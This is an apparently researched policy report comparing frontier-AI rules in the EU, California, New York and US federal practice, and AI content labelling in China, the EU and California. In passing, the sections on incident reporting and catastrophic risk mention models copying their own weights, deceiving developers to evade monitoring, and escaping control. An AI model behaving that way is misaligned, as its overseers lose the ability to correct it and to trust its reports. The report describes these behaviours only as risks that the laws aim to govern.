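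The Code lists dangerous tendencies that could be sources of these risks, including "misalignment with human intent", "misalignment with human values" and "lawlessness". Lawlessness means acting without reasonable regard for the legal duties that a person in the same position would have. Avoiding lawlessness is close to the legal alignment that Kolt and colleagues propose. However, developers only have to look for lawlessness when they identify risks. The Code does not require them to train a model to obey the law.

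For each risk, the developer writes scenarios, tests the model, works out how harm could occur and estimates its probability and severity. The tests must be "at least state-of-the-art" and include open-ended exploration as well as fixed tasks. The estimate can be a probability distribution or just a word such as "moderate".

The developer then decides whether the risk is acceptable. For the four compulsory risks it must define "systemic risk tiers", which are measurable levels based mainly on what the model can do. At least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. The Code does not set the tiers itself. For cyber offence, a company might set one tier at finding known types of flaw in small programs and a higher one at breaking into a well-defended network without human help. The developer must also leave a safety margin, because its tests may have missed something and users may get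 around its safeguards.

If the risk is not acceptable, the developer has to restrict or withhold the model, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. It might filter the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests or initially give access only to vetted users. It must also protect the model from theft by attackers including a group equivalent to about ten experienced professionals, working for several months with a budget of up to €1 million. This duty ends if a more capable model is already free to download, because an attacker would then gain little by stealing the weaker one.

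The developer must give the AI Office a model report by the time of release. The report must justify the developer's decision to proceed, describe the conditions under which that justification would fail, and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. If no independent evaluator took part, the developer must explain why. The report also contains the model's specification: the principles it should follow, how it should rank conflicting instructions, the topics it should refuse, and its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before a conversation starts). Officials therefore learn how the developer wants its model to behave, but the Code lets the developer decide what goes in the specification.

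After release, the developer must report serious incidents by deadlines that depend on the harm. Once it learns that its model was involved, it has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach (including a model copying its own weights out of secure storage), ten for a death, and fifteen for a breach of fundamental-rights law or serious damage to health, property or the environment. The developer must also update the report on its most capable models at least every six months, unless little has changed or a replacement is about to appear.

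### Who decides what is acceptable

The developer decides, and the AI Office can dispute the decision. Unlike China's standard, the Code has no pass mark, so two developers could set their risk tiers for biological weapons at different levels and both comply, if each could justify its choice.

This gives a company an incentive to set its tiers so that its next model falls just below the one that would require expensive safeguards. The Code weakens this incentive somewhat, because officials see the tiers, the reasons for them and the test results, and can compare companies. The public can check much less, because a signatory only has to publish summaries of its framework and reports if publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

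The Code also takes its standard of quality partly from the industry. It defines "best practice" as what providers of these models accept as the best way to handle risk, and "state of the art" as something beyond that. American juries also consider industry custom when they decide whether a company took reasonable care. A developer that followed the Code could not defend a weak test merely by showing that its rivals ran the same one. But the companies under supervision still mostly determine what the most advanced practice is. For risks that science cannot yet fully assess, the Code's recitals also invoke the precautionary principle, a long-standing part of European environmental law.

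Whether the AI Office can challenge a developer's judgement depends on its staff. It has 145 people in six teams, with 38 in the AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance, according to a Commission official cited in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). The Code's chairs had recommended 100 for the safety unit alone. They also advised the Commission to use head-hunters and offer much higher pay, as Britain's AI Security Institute does. The Commission has asked for 38 more posts in the 2027 budget. The current safety team has to examine reports from up to 15 developers, each with its own tiers and tests, so it will probably have to accept many of their claims without checking them.

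### What signing the Code does

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI from the United States, and Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha from Europe. Many of the others are small companies to which only the transparency and copyright chapters are relevant. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot are not on the list.

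A company that refuses to sign the Code must still comply with the Act. Under *Article 55*, a provider that follows neither an approved code nor a harmonised standard must show the Commission "alternative adequate means" of compliance. Meta therefore has the same legal duties as Google but must find its own way to prove that it meets them. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU Releases Final Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), regulators may also examine Meta more closely.

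Signatories can use the Code as evidence of compliance, and the Commission has promised them a lighter administrative burden. They do not gain the presumption of conformity that comes with a harmonised standard. The recitals of the Digital Omnibus describe the codes as having "limited legal effect". A company that signs the Code but follows it imperfectly could still be fined under the Act. The main benefit of signing is an agreed format for discussions with the AI Office.

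### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, gain access to models for evaluation, order corrections and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Christoph (2026) calculates in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that 3 percent would be more than €9 billion for Google's parent, Alphabet.

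The Commission would normally start by requesting information. If the answers are inadequate, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts, with access to the source code if necessary. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, it can then request safeguards or require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. This last power comes from product-safety law, but a recall is hard to apply to a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

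Other parts of the procedure come from competition law, which the Commission has enforced against large companies for decades. A provider under scrutiny can offer commitments, and the Commission can make them binding and close the matter without finding an infringement. A company can challenge a fine in the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it. China's Measures on generative AI, by contrast, provide no appeal against a refused filing. Legal tradition explains this difference well, since EU courts reviewed the Commission's decisions long before anyone proposed an AI law.

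The Omnibus extended the AI Office's supervision from models to many products built on them. If one company develops both the model and the chatbot, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, the AI Office now generally supervises both. For such products, it can also inspect the company's European premises, copy its records and impose daily penalties until it cooperates. Companies that build on somebody else's model can complain about the model's provider through a channel described in the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026).

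It is unclear how firmly the Commission will use these powers. Christoph looks to its record under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, where it opened proceedings against X within months but fined nobody in the first year. Political pressure from Washington is now strong. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a separate competition law in July 2026, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies, according to Soares. The AI Office has nevertheless opened inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic over incidents involving their AI agents, Constantin (2026) reported in October in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

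### The Digital Omnibus and the delay

The delay that the Commission proposed in November 2025 is now law. The final regulation is dated 8 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk rules would have applied. According to Christoph, the original proposal made the length of the delay depend on whether standards were ready. The final text sets fixed dates instead.

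| Rules | Earlier date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses in Annex III, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images without consent | None | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
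| Commission's enforcement of those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

An exemption for older products increases the effect of the delay. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply does not have to meet them unless its design changes significantly. A hiring tool first sold in November 2027 could therefore stay on sale for years without a conformity assessment. Systems intended for public authorities lose this exemption in August 2030.

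According to the recitals, legislators delayed the rules because the standards were late, many national authorities were not in place, and compliance was proving more expensive than expected. The Act's reliance on private standards bodies therefore contributed to the delay, but EU law did not require legislators to wait. Harmonised standards are voluntary, so the requirements could have applied without them, and the Act already allowed the Commission to issue "common specifications" as a substitute. The delay was a political choice by legislators, who decided that applying the rules on time would cost companies too much and accepted that job applicants and patients would be protected later.

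Concern for European industry explains the pattern of the changes better than American pressure does. The rules for general-purpose models fall most heavily on American companies, yet legislators kept those rules and let the Commission's powers begin on schedule. The changes mainly benefit makers of high-risk systems and regulated products, many of whom are European. Machinery manufacturers did especially well, since most of the Act's high-risk requirements no longer apply to them directly. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into machinery law by August 2028.

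Politics delayed the Act's requirements and narrowed their scope in places, but did not change its method. Makers of hiring software still face the same sequence of requirements, standards, assessment and surveillance, but 16 months later. The Omnibus also instructs the Commission to request further standards. It tightened the Act by adding the ban on AI for intimate images, which shows that legislators were willing to impose new duties when the harm was obvious and the cost to most companies was small.

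### The Brussels effect

In work that began in 2012, Anu Bradford argued that the EU often regulates the rest of the world without trying to, which she called the Brussels effect. A company that wants access to the EU's large market has to follow its rules. If making separate versions of a product is difficult or expensive, the company will apply the European rules everywhere. For AI, the theory predicts that large developers will accept the EU's rules instead of leaving the market, and that they will change how they treat users outside Europe.

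The list of signatories supports the first prediction, since most of the leading American developers signed the Code, a voluntary document that commits them to sending unredacted reports to a European regulator. There is also some reason to expect the second, because a developer normally tests a model for dangerous capabilities once, before release, and people in Texas and Portugal then use the same model. If the Code leads a company to test better for biological risk, people in both places benefit. Reporting is easier to confine to Europe, since a company can send its model report only to the AI Office.

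It is hard to show that the Code changed what companies do. Anthropic and OpenAI published safety frameworks in 2023 that set levels of dangerous capability and safeguards for each, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. The Code came out more than a year later and requires much the same thing. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* quotes Henna Virkkunen, the responsible Commissioner, describing it as "co-designed by AI stakeholders". In this case the Commission seems to have taken ideas from California and turned them into a regulatory expectation for companies. The Code probably makes it harder for companies to abandon these practices quietly, and it adds deadlines and a regulator who reads the reports. That effect would be real, but smaller than the one Bradford's theory describes.

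The choices of the companies that held back support the same conclusion. xAI accepted the chapter closest to what American developers were already doing and rejected the one on copyright, which could have required more costly changes. Bradford's theory works best for products that a company cannot easily divide by region, but Meta could easily divide access to its Llama 3.2 models with a licence condition. In 2024 it licensed the image-reading versions to users around the world but excluded people and companies based in the EU, mainly because of a dispute over European data protection law.

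These rules are harder to enforce against Chinese developers. Europeans can download models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, and a provider that places a model above the threshold on the EU market has the same duties whether or not it has signed the Code. But the Commission's main sanction is a fine, which is difficult to collect from a company with no European offices, staff or revenue. Of the three, Alibaba has the most to lose because it sells cloud computing and consumer goods in Europe.

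## American state disclosure laws and federal control of model releases

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have their headquarters in California and have all signed the EU's Code of Practice. Since 1 January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has required them to publish a safety framework much like the one they send to the EU under the Code. New York has passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Neither law lets a state official stop a release on safety grounds. The federal government had no statute on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, but in June 2026 it forced Anthropic to withdraw two of them.

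### What California counts as a catastrophe

*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), AGORA's archived copy of SB 53, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained using more than 10^26 operations. A company that has trained or started to train such a model is a "frontier developer". It is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Most of the duties and all of the fines apply only to large frontier developers. Brookings, a Washington research institute, estimates that there are about five to eight of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

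The law deals with "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. An earlier draft, described in a California State Assembly committee analysis, set the first figure at 100 people. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things:

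- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evading the control of its developer or user

If a chatbot's bad medical advice killed 60 people over a year, the deaths would fall outside this definition, because they came from many incidents and the chatbot did none of the three things the definition lists. It also excludes discriminatory hiring software and anything a model writes about politics. The definition covers three of the four risks that every signatory of the EU's Code must assess, but not harmful manipulation. It has almost nothing in common with the 31 risks in China's standard for chatbots.

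The comparison with human crimes resembles the Code's treatment of "lawlessness" in models. The comparison will be hard to apply because murder depends on the killer's state of mind, and the statute does not specify how a court should establish a model's state of mind.

### What the company publishes and reports

A large frontier developer must publish a framework on its website and follow it. The framework covers ten subjects, including how the company decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, which safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside evaluators and how it protects unreleased models from theft. It must also address the risks from the company's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around staff oversight. If the company materially changes the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons for the change.

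Developers must publish a transparency report for each new frontier model by the day of its release. A smaller developer's report can be little more than a list of the model's languages, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It may redact trade secrets and security details, but it must explain the redactions and keep the full text for five years.

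The EU's Code gives the regulator more information than the public, whereas California does not routinely receive fuller versions of the redacted documents available to the public. The state's disaster agency, the Office of Emergency Services, does receive incident reports and, normally every three months, a confidential summary of the risks from internal use.

A developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Most kinds of incident count only if they cause actual harm. If a model copied its own weights to an outside server and nobody was hurt, the clause on stolen weights would not apply, but the EU's Code would require a report within five days. Harm is not required when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The developer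 must report such deception unless it happened in a test designed to provoke it.

Published documents may omit the most important information, so the act also protects employees who disclose it. A developer may not punish employees who work on these risks for reporting a substantial danger or a breach of the act to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager. Large developers must provide an anonymous reporting channel. If an employee shows in court that a disclosure contributed to a punishment such as dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have taken the same action anyway. An engineer on another team who finds the same problem is protected only by California's general whistleblower law.

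The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. For a company with annual revenue just over $500 million, that is 0.2 percent of revenue. The EU's maximum for the same company would be €15 million.

A large developer can also be liable for breaking its own framework, which makes SB 53 more than a disclosure law. But that liability gives companies a reason to promise little. No official can reject a framework because its danger levels are set too high, so a company can satisfy the act by publishing and following a weak one. The AI Office in Brussels can at least dispute where a company sets those levels.

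### New York's version

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it. In her memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected to "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". On 27 March 2026 she signed amendments that replaced the act's text with one that mostly copies California's law, including the 10^26 threshold and the definition of catastrophic risk. The main differences from California's law are in the amending bill published by the New York State Senate.

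| Subject | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe it occurred |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Filing needed to operate | None | Disclosure statement, renewed at least every two years |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
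| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None in the act |

A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement. The contents of the statement are very different from those of a Chinese filing, although the two procedures look similar. The statement lists the company, its offices, its contact people and, for a privately held company, anyone who owns 5 percent or more. It includes no test results, and the act gives the state office no power to refuse it because a model is dangerous. A company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day.

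The new office could become more important than the filing. It can write rules and may consider requiring further reports, including copies of the frameworks. Developers have to pay the office's costs. A financial regulator used to supervising banks might ask more of AI companies than an emergency agency would.

### How each law counts computation

Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25, operations, using the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. That is more than three times the EU's threshold and just over a third of the American one, so the developer would have the EU's extra duties for this model but none in California or New York.

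Both states also count the computation used for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, so the answer could change after the first training run. Here the developer could use another 6.4 × 10^25 operations, almost twice as many as in the original run, before reaching the threshold.

The EU counts more kinds of computation than the American state laws do. A recital of the AI Act includes all computation meant to improve a model's capabilities before release, and gives synthetic data generation as an example. If the developer had also used 2 × 10^25 operations to generate training text with an older model, its European total would be 5.6 × 10^25. Its American total would probably still be 3.6 × 10^25, because the state laws list training and modifications but do not mention synthetic data.

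Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. If he counted operations as the statute does, SB 53 does not require a transparency report for any of those models, although Anthropic is one of the companies legislators had in mind. A developer can still publish such reports voluntarily, but the state could not fine it for stopping.

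The European Commission can respond to this problem by designating a model below its threshold. California's Department of Technology can only recommend a new definition, in annual reports due from January 2027, and the legislature would have to adopt it.

### Why the states chose disclosure

California's legislature first tried to control releases directly. SB 1047, which it passed in 2024, would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and required them to be able to shut their models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The law firm Goodwin (2025) describes SB 1047 as a stricter version of SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. The draft of SB 53 with the 100-person figure still required outside audits from 2030. The final text only requires a company to describe how it uses third parties.

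In New York, too, the governor rejected a restriction on releases that legislators had approved. The RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 also prohibited releases that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor's amendments removed the prohibition.

Legislators also have a constitutional reason for caution. American courts are especially hostile to prior restraint, a government ban on speech before it occurs, and a rule requiring developers to get permission before publishing a model's weights might count as one. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, says it is an open question whether weights are speech, but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system regardless. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that recent Supreme Court rulings have left even the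 federal government little room to regulate models that anyone can download.

Disclosure laws are safer in court, but courts can still block them. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by requiring social media companies to explain how they define categories such as hate speech. SB 53 mostly avoids this problem because it requires disclosures about weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control rather than opinions. The same concern may help explain why its list omits manipulation. But free-speech law did not stop two legislatures from voting to limit releases, so the governors' objections explain the outcome more directly.

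Legal tradition is most visible in what the acts leave to the courts. California's legislature found that safety would depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to "foreseeable risks", both terms from negligence law. Neither act limits existing legal remedies. New York's creates no private right to sue over a violation of the act itself, but an injured person can still bring a tort suit. In such a suit, a developer's published framework would be useful evidence, because a jury could compare the company's promises with its conduct.

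Disclosure also suited the industry. The legislature found that the major developers already published such frameworks voluntarily but inconsistently. SB 53 turned this practice into a duty, as the EU's Code had done two months earlier.

### Federal policy from 2023 to June 2026

The 10^26 threshold began as a federal rule. President Biden's order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute, to require developers of models above the threshold to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but both state laws still use its figure and its phrase "integer or floating-point operations".

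Trump's order of 11 December 2025 opposed a "patchwork" of state AI rules, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), which expected the states to challenge any concrete step the administration took. The order directed White House advisers to work with Congress on a uniform federal policy that would override state AI laws (Morrison Foerster, 2025). Opposition in Congress, including from Republicans, had delayed an earlier draft, and the final order limited what the legislation should override.

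A president cannot cancel a state statute by executive order. Congress has to override it, or a court has to find that it conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, and it allows the state to accept federal incident reporting in place of its own if the federal rules are at least roughly as strict.

The White House published its framework for legislation in March 2026. The framework touches on children's privacy, copyright and workforce training but is vague about what Congress should do, according to Built In's *Trump's AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained*. The White House also opposed creating any new AI regulator, preferring to rely on existing agencies for each sector.

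Federal policy changed after Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its new model, Mythos, was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published by the White House as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order directed officials to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before other trusted partners, whom the government would help choose, received it. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* reports that an earlier version allowed 90 days. It adds that the public may wait longer than 30 days because a general release usually follows the partners' trial.

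The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the order covers, using a classified benchmark of their "advanced cyber capabilities" rather than a compute threshold. A model trained with 3.6 × 10^25 operations could therefore fall outside California's law but still be covered by the federal framework. Because the benchmark measures only cyber capability, the order would not cover a model that deceived its users but had weak cyber capabilities.

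Section 3 also states that the order does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. Even so, Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* called it the federal government's most far-reaching move into the AI market. That seems exaggerated on the text alone, because the order invited cooperation whereas Biden's had compelled reports, but it seemed less so ten days later.

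### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence to export or transfer its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), press reports attributed the letter to a warning from another American company. That company had told senior officials that researchers had found a way past the models' safeguards and could use the models to discover unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them.

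Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and also present in other companies' models. The order formally applied only to foreigners, but Anthropic could not separate them from American users at short notice, so late that night it disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone.

The Commerce Department had often used "is-informed" letters of this kind, which tell a company privately that it needs a licence for a particular export. It had sent many to makers of chips and chip-making equipment about specific customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) describes the method as familiar but the breadth of this letter as unprecedented, because the letter covered every foreign national.

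The letter relied on two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The export regulations also let the department require a licence for items that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown identifies three weaknesses in this reasoning.

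The department had never before treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The statute defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use another item, and the letter did not name such an item.

It also treated use of a model over the internet as an export. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on its website, the department had said that remote access to software was not an export. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought the department had none.

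Finally, the rule on military intelligence concerns particular countries, but the letter also applied to people from other countries, such as a Canadian accountant. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the letter set aside, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers. The 2018 act exempts decisions made under it from the usual judicial review of federal agencies, so a challenger has fewer arguments than in an ordinary case against a regulator.

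The government relaxed the controls in stages. A second letter on 26 June allowed a list of trusted partners to use Mythos 5 and Anthropic's foreign employees to work with it again, but Fable 5 stayed offline. The department ended the controls on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026), and Anthropic had restored access worldwide by 1 July, 19 days after the first letter.

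In return, Anthropic committed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, according to a letter seen by Reuters and reported by the German broadcaster DW. Lutnick wrote that the department could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

### Whether this amounts to licensing

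In October 2026 the website Lawfare published *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI…* by Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a research institute close to the Democratic Party. Conner (2026) treats the result of the administration's steps as licensing in practice. He had made the case at length in the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). He argued there that the steps together created a licensing system, though no single step did, because after June every developer knew what could happen to a company that displeased the government.

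OpenAI's GPT-5.6 is his best evidence. OpenAI showed the model to the government and planned an open launch. The government asked it to start with a small group of partners instead, and on 26 June OpenAI did so. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. As under a licensing system, OpenAI had waited for officials to agree before releasing a finished model widely. The company said it did not think such a process should become "the long-term default", according to the consultancy RANE (2026).

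Critics on the right reached the same conclusion. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) recalls its author's warning, when Trump signed the order, that the voluntary programme was really involuntary. The newsletter Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls it the worst kind of licensing, arbitrary and after the fact. It also notes that Anthropic itself thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases.

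The label fits OpenAI's case better than Anthropic's. Anthropic had already released Fable 5 when the government acted, so the June letter worked more like a product recall than a refused licence. No published rule requires developers to submit models or makes it an offence to release one without asking. One approval and one forced withdrawal, both within a month, are weak evidence of how officials will treat the next ten models. But the government clearly has a credible threat, and a company with billions of dollars at stake may well behave as if it needed permission.

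Some critics thought the administration was pursuing a vendetta against Anthropic rather than a policy. The Department of War had designated the company a supply-chain risk in February, during a dispute over military use of its models. The R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026) quotes Adam Thierer as saying that the administration's priority had become "taking down Anthropic". The restrictions on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 suggest that this is not the complete explanation. Still, OpenAI received a request and Anthropic an order, and without published criteria, outsiders cannot tell whether the government treated them differently because of their models or their politics.

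Four days before the first letter, an article on Just Security had argued that courts would immediately block any mandatory permit system without plausible statutory backing. The administration relied on a statute, but it may not be sufficient. A court may never decide whether it is, because the government lifted the controls after 18 days and judges usually decline to rule on an order that is no longer in force. Conner wants Congress to replace these improvised controls with a law that lets the government temporarily restrict a dangerous model, with public disclosure and access to the courts. Members of Congress introduced early bills on the subject in the summer.

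Legal tradition explains how American presidents act on AI better than it explains what they choose to do. When Congress passes no law on a new problem, presidents look for powers in existing laws, as Biden did with the Defense Production Act and Trump with export controls. But Trump tried to remove state regulation in December and blocked a model in June, under the same Constitution. The most likely cause of that reversal is Mythos, which turned AI from an economic question into one of national security.

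Federal control of model releases resembles China's filing procedure in one respect. Officials in both countries describe a step as voluntary or administrative even though it can decide whether a product launches. But Chinese start-ups can read the standard they have to meet, while the White House completed its framework in August 2026 and had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that around early November the White House refused to hand over key documents, despite an agreement with a non-profit group that had sued for them.

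Conner notes that outsiders cannot tell whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, an American developer could face contradictory demands, because the European Commission can require access to the same model.

It is also unclear who makes the decisions. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), staff at the Commerce Department's nominally independent centre for AI testing and standards have been reporting informally to a White House office. A developer that disagreed with the centre's technical findings might therefore have to argue its case to the president's advisers.

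## Labels on AI-generated content

The EU, California and China adopted rules on labelling AI-generated video in 2024 and 2025, and all three now require a hidden mark that software can read. In her comparison for the University of Turku, Sun finds their convergence on labelling particularly notable. Labels are therefore a good test of whether a shared requirement has the same effect under different laws.

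In August 2025 Wang Hao, who runs a guesthouse in the Chinese city of Lanzhou, posted a short AI-generated video celebrating his "new Maybach". Nothing on the screen indicated that AI had generated it. People congratulated him, and old friends phoned to ask for loans. According to Xinhua's *China's AI content-labelling rules tame risks* (2026), the car existed only in the video, and Wang owned a van worth less than a tenth as much. China's labelling rules took effect a few weeks later, on 1 September.

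### One video under three laws

If Wang made the video in China today, the company behind the AI tool, the platform and Wang himself would all have duties. The *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), available in English from AGORA, require the company to put a conspicuous label on the opening screen or next to the player. The company must also put a hidden label in the file's metadata, the descriptive information stored with the video. The hidden label includes the company's name or code and a reference number for the video.

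The Standardization Administration of China's national standard, *Labeling method for content generated by artificial intelligence* (2025), covers both kinds of label. It is mandatory, unlike the recommended standard for testing chatbots. Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling* describes mandatory national standards as having almost the same authority as law.

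Wang must declare the video as AI-generated when he posts it, but even if he does, the platform must check the metadata. If it finds the hidden label, it must tell viewers that the video is AI-generated. If the label is missing but Wang has declared the video, the platform must tell viewers that it may be AI-generated. If he has declared nothing and the platform detects a visible label or other traces of AI, it must mark the video as suspected AI content.

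In the EU, Article 50 of the AI Act requires the provider of an AI tool to mark the tool's output in a machine-readable way so that it can be detected as artificial. The "deployer", the person or organisation using the tool, must disclose deepfakes, which are realistic images, audio or video that people could mistake for the real thing. The Act does not treat purely personal use as deployment, so Wang could fool his friends with the video without adding a visible label. If he used it to advertise his guesthouse, he would have to disclose that it was artificial.

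These duties began on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus gave providers of tools already on the market until 2 December to add the machine-readable marks, according to *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026). Independent experts drew up a code of practice on how to comply (Munch, 2026, *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*). The code is voluntary, but Jones Day expects it to become an important reference point for showing compliance (*European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice*, 2026).

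California's AI Transparency Act also became operative on 2 August 2026, under an amendment in AGORA's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)* (2025). SB 1000 amended it again on 30 September. In the text published by CalMatters (2026), the Act covers anyone who produces a generative AI system that the public can use in California, however few users it has. Where technically feasible, the provider must embed a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio. The disclosure gives the provider's name, the system and its version, the time and date, a unique identifier, and whether the system created or altered the content. The provider must also offer a free tool that reads these disclosures.

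Wang would have no duties under California's Act, and his viewers would see no label unless the platform chose to add one. From 1 January 2027, platforms with more than 2 million monthly users must check for hidden data in widely adopted formats and show viewers what they find, and they may not knowingly remove that data. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation.

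| | China | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden mark | Provider's name or code, reference number | Machine-readable sign that the content is artificial | Provider, system, time, unique identifier |
| Visible label | Realistic video, added by the tool's provider | Deepfakes, disclosed by the deployer | Not required |
| Person who posts | Must declare AI content | Must disclose a deepfake, unless the use is personal | No duty |
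| Platform | Checks for marks and labels suspected AI content | No duty under Article 50 | Reads and displays standard marks from 2027 |
| Applies to text | Yes | Yes | No |

The EU regulates platforms through the Digital Services Act, which lists marking deepfakes among the measures that very large platforms can take to reduce systemic risks.

### Tracing a video to a person

The hidden marks in China and California contain similar information, but the two governments want them for partly different reasons. According to the Cyberspace Administration's announcement of the Measures, reposted by zgm.cn, labels both alert viewers and help with supervision and tracing. The second function is clearest in the rule on unlabelled copies. A film studio, for example, can ask an AI company for a video without the visible label. The company may supply it after making clear that the studio is now responsible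 for labelling, but it must keep the relevant logs for at least six months. Officials who later find the video circulating without a label can use the reference number and the logs to look for whoever requested it.

California's Act protects the anonymity of people who make AI content. The verification tool may not reveal personal information in a file unless the person concerned expressly consents. A Californian who checked Wang's video could learn which company's system made it but not that Wang was the user. Police could still try to obtain the company's account records through the courts, but the Act does not require the company to keep any.

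### China's penalties in 2026

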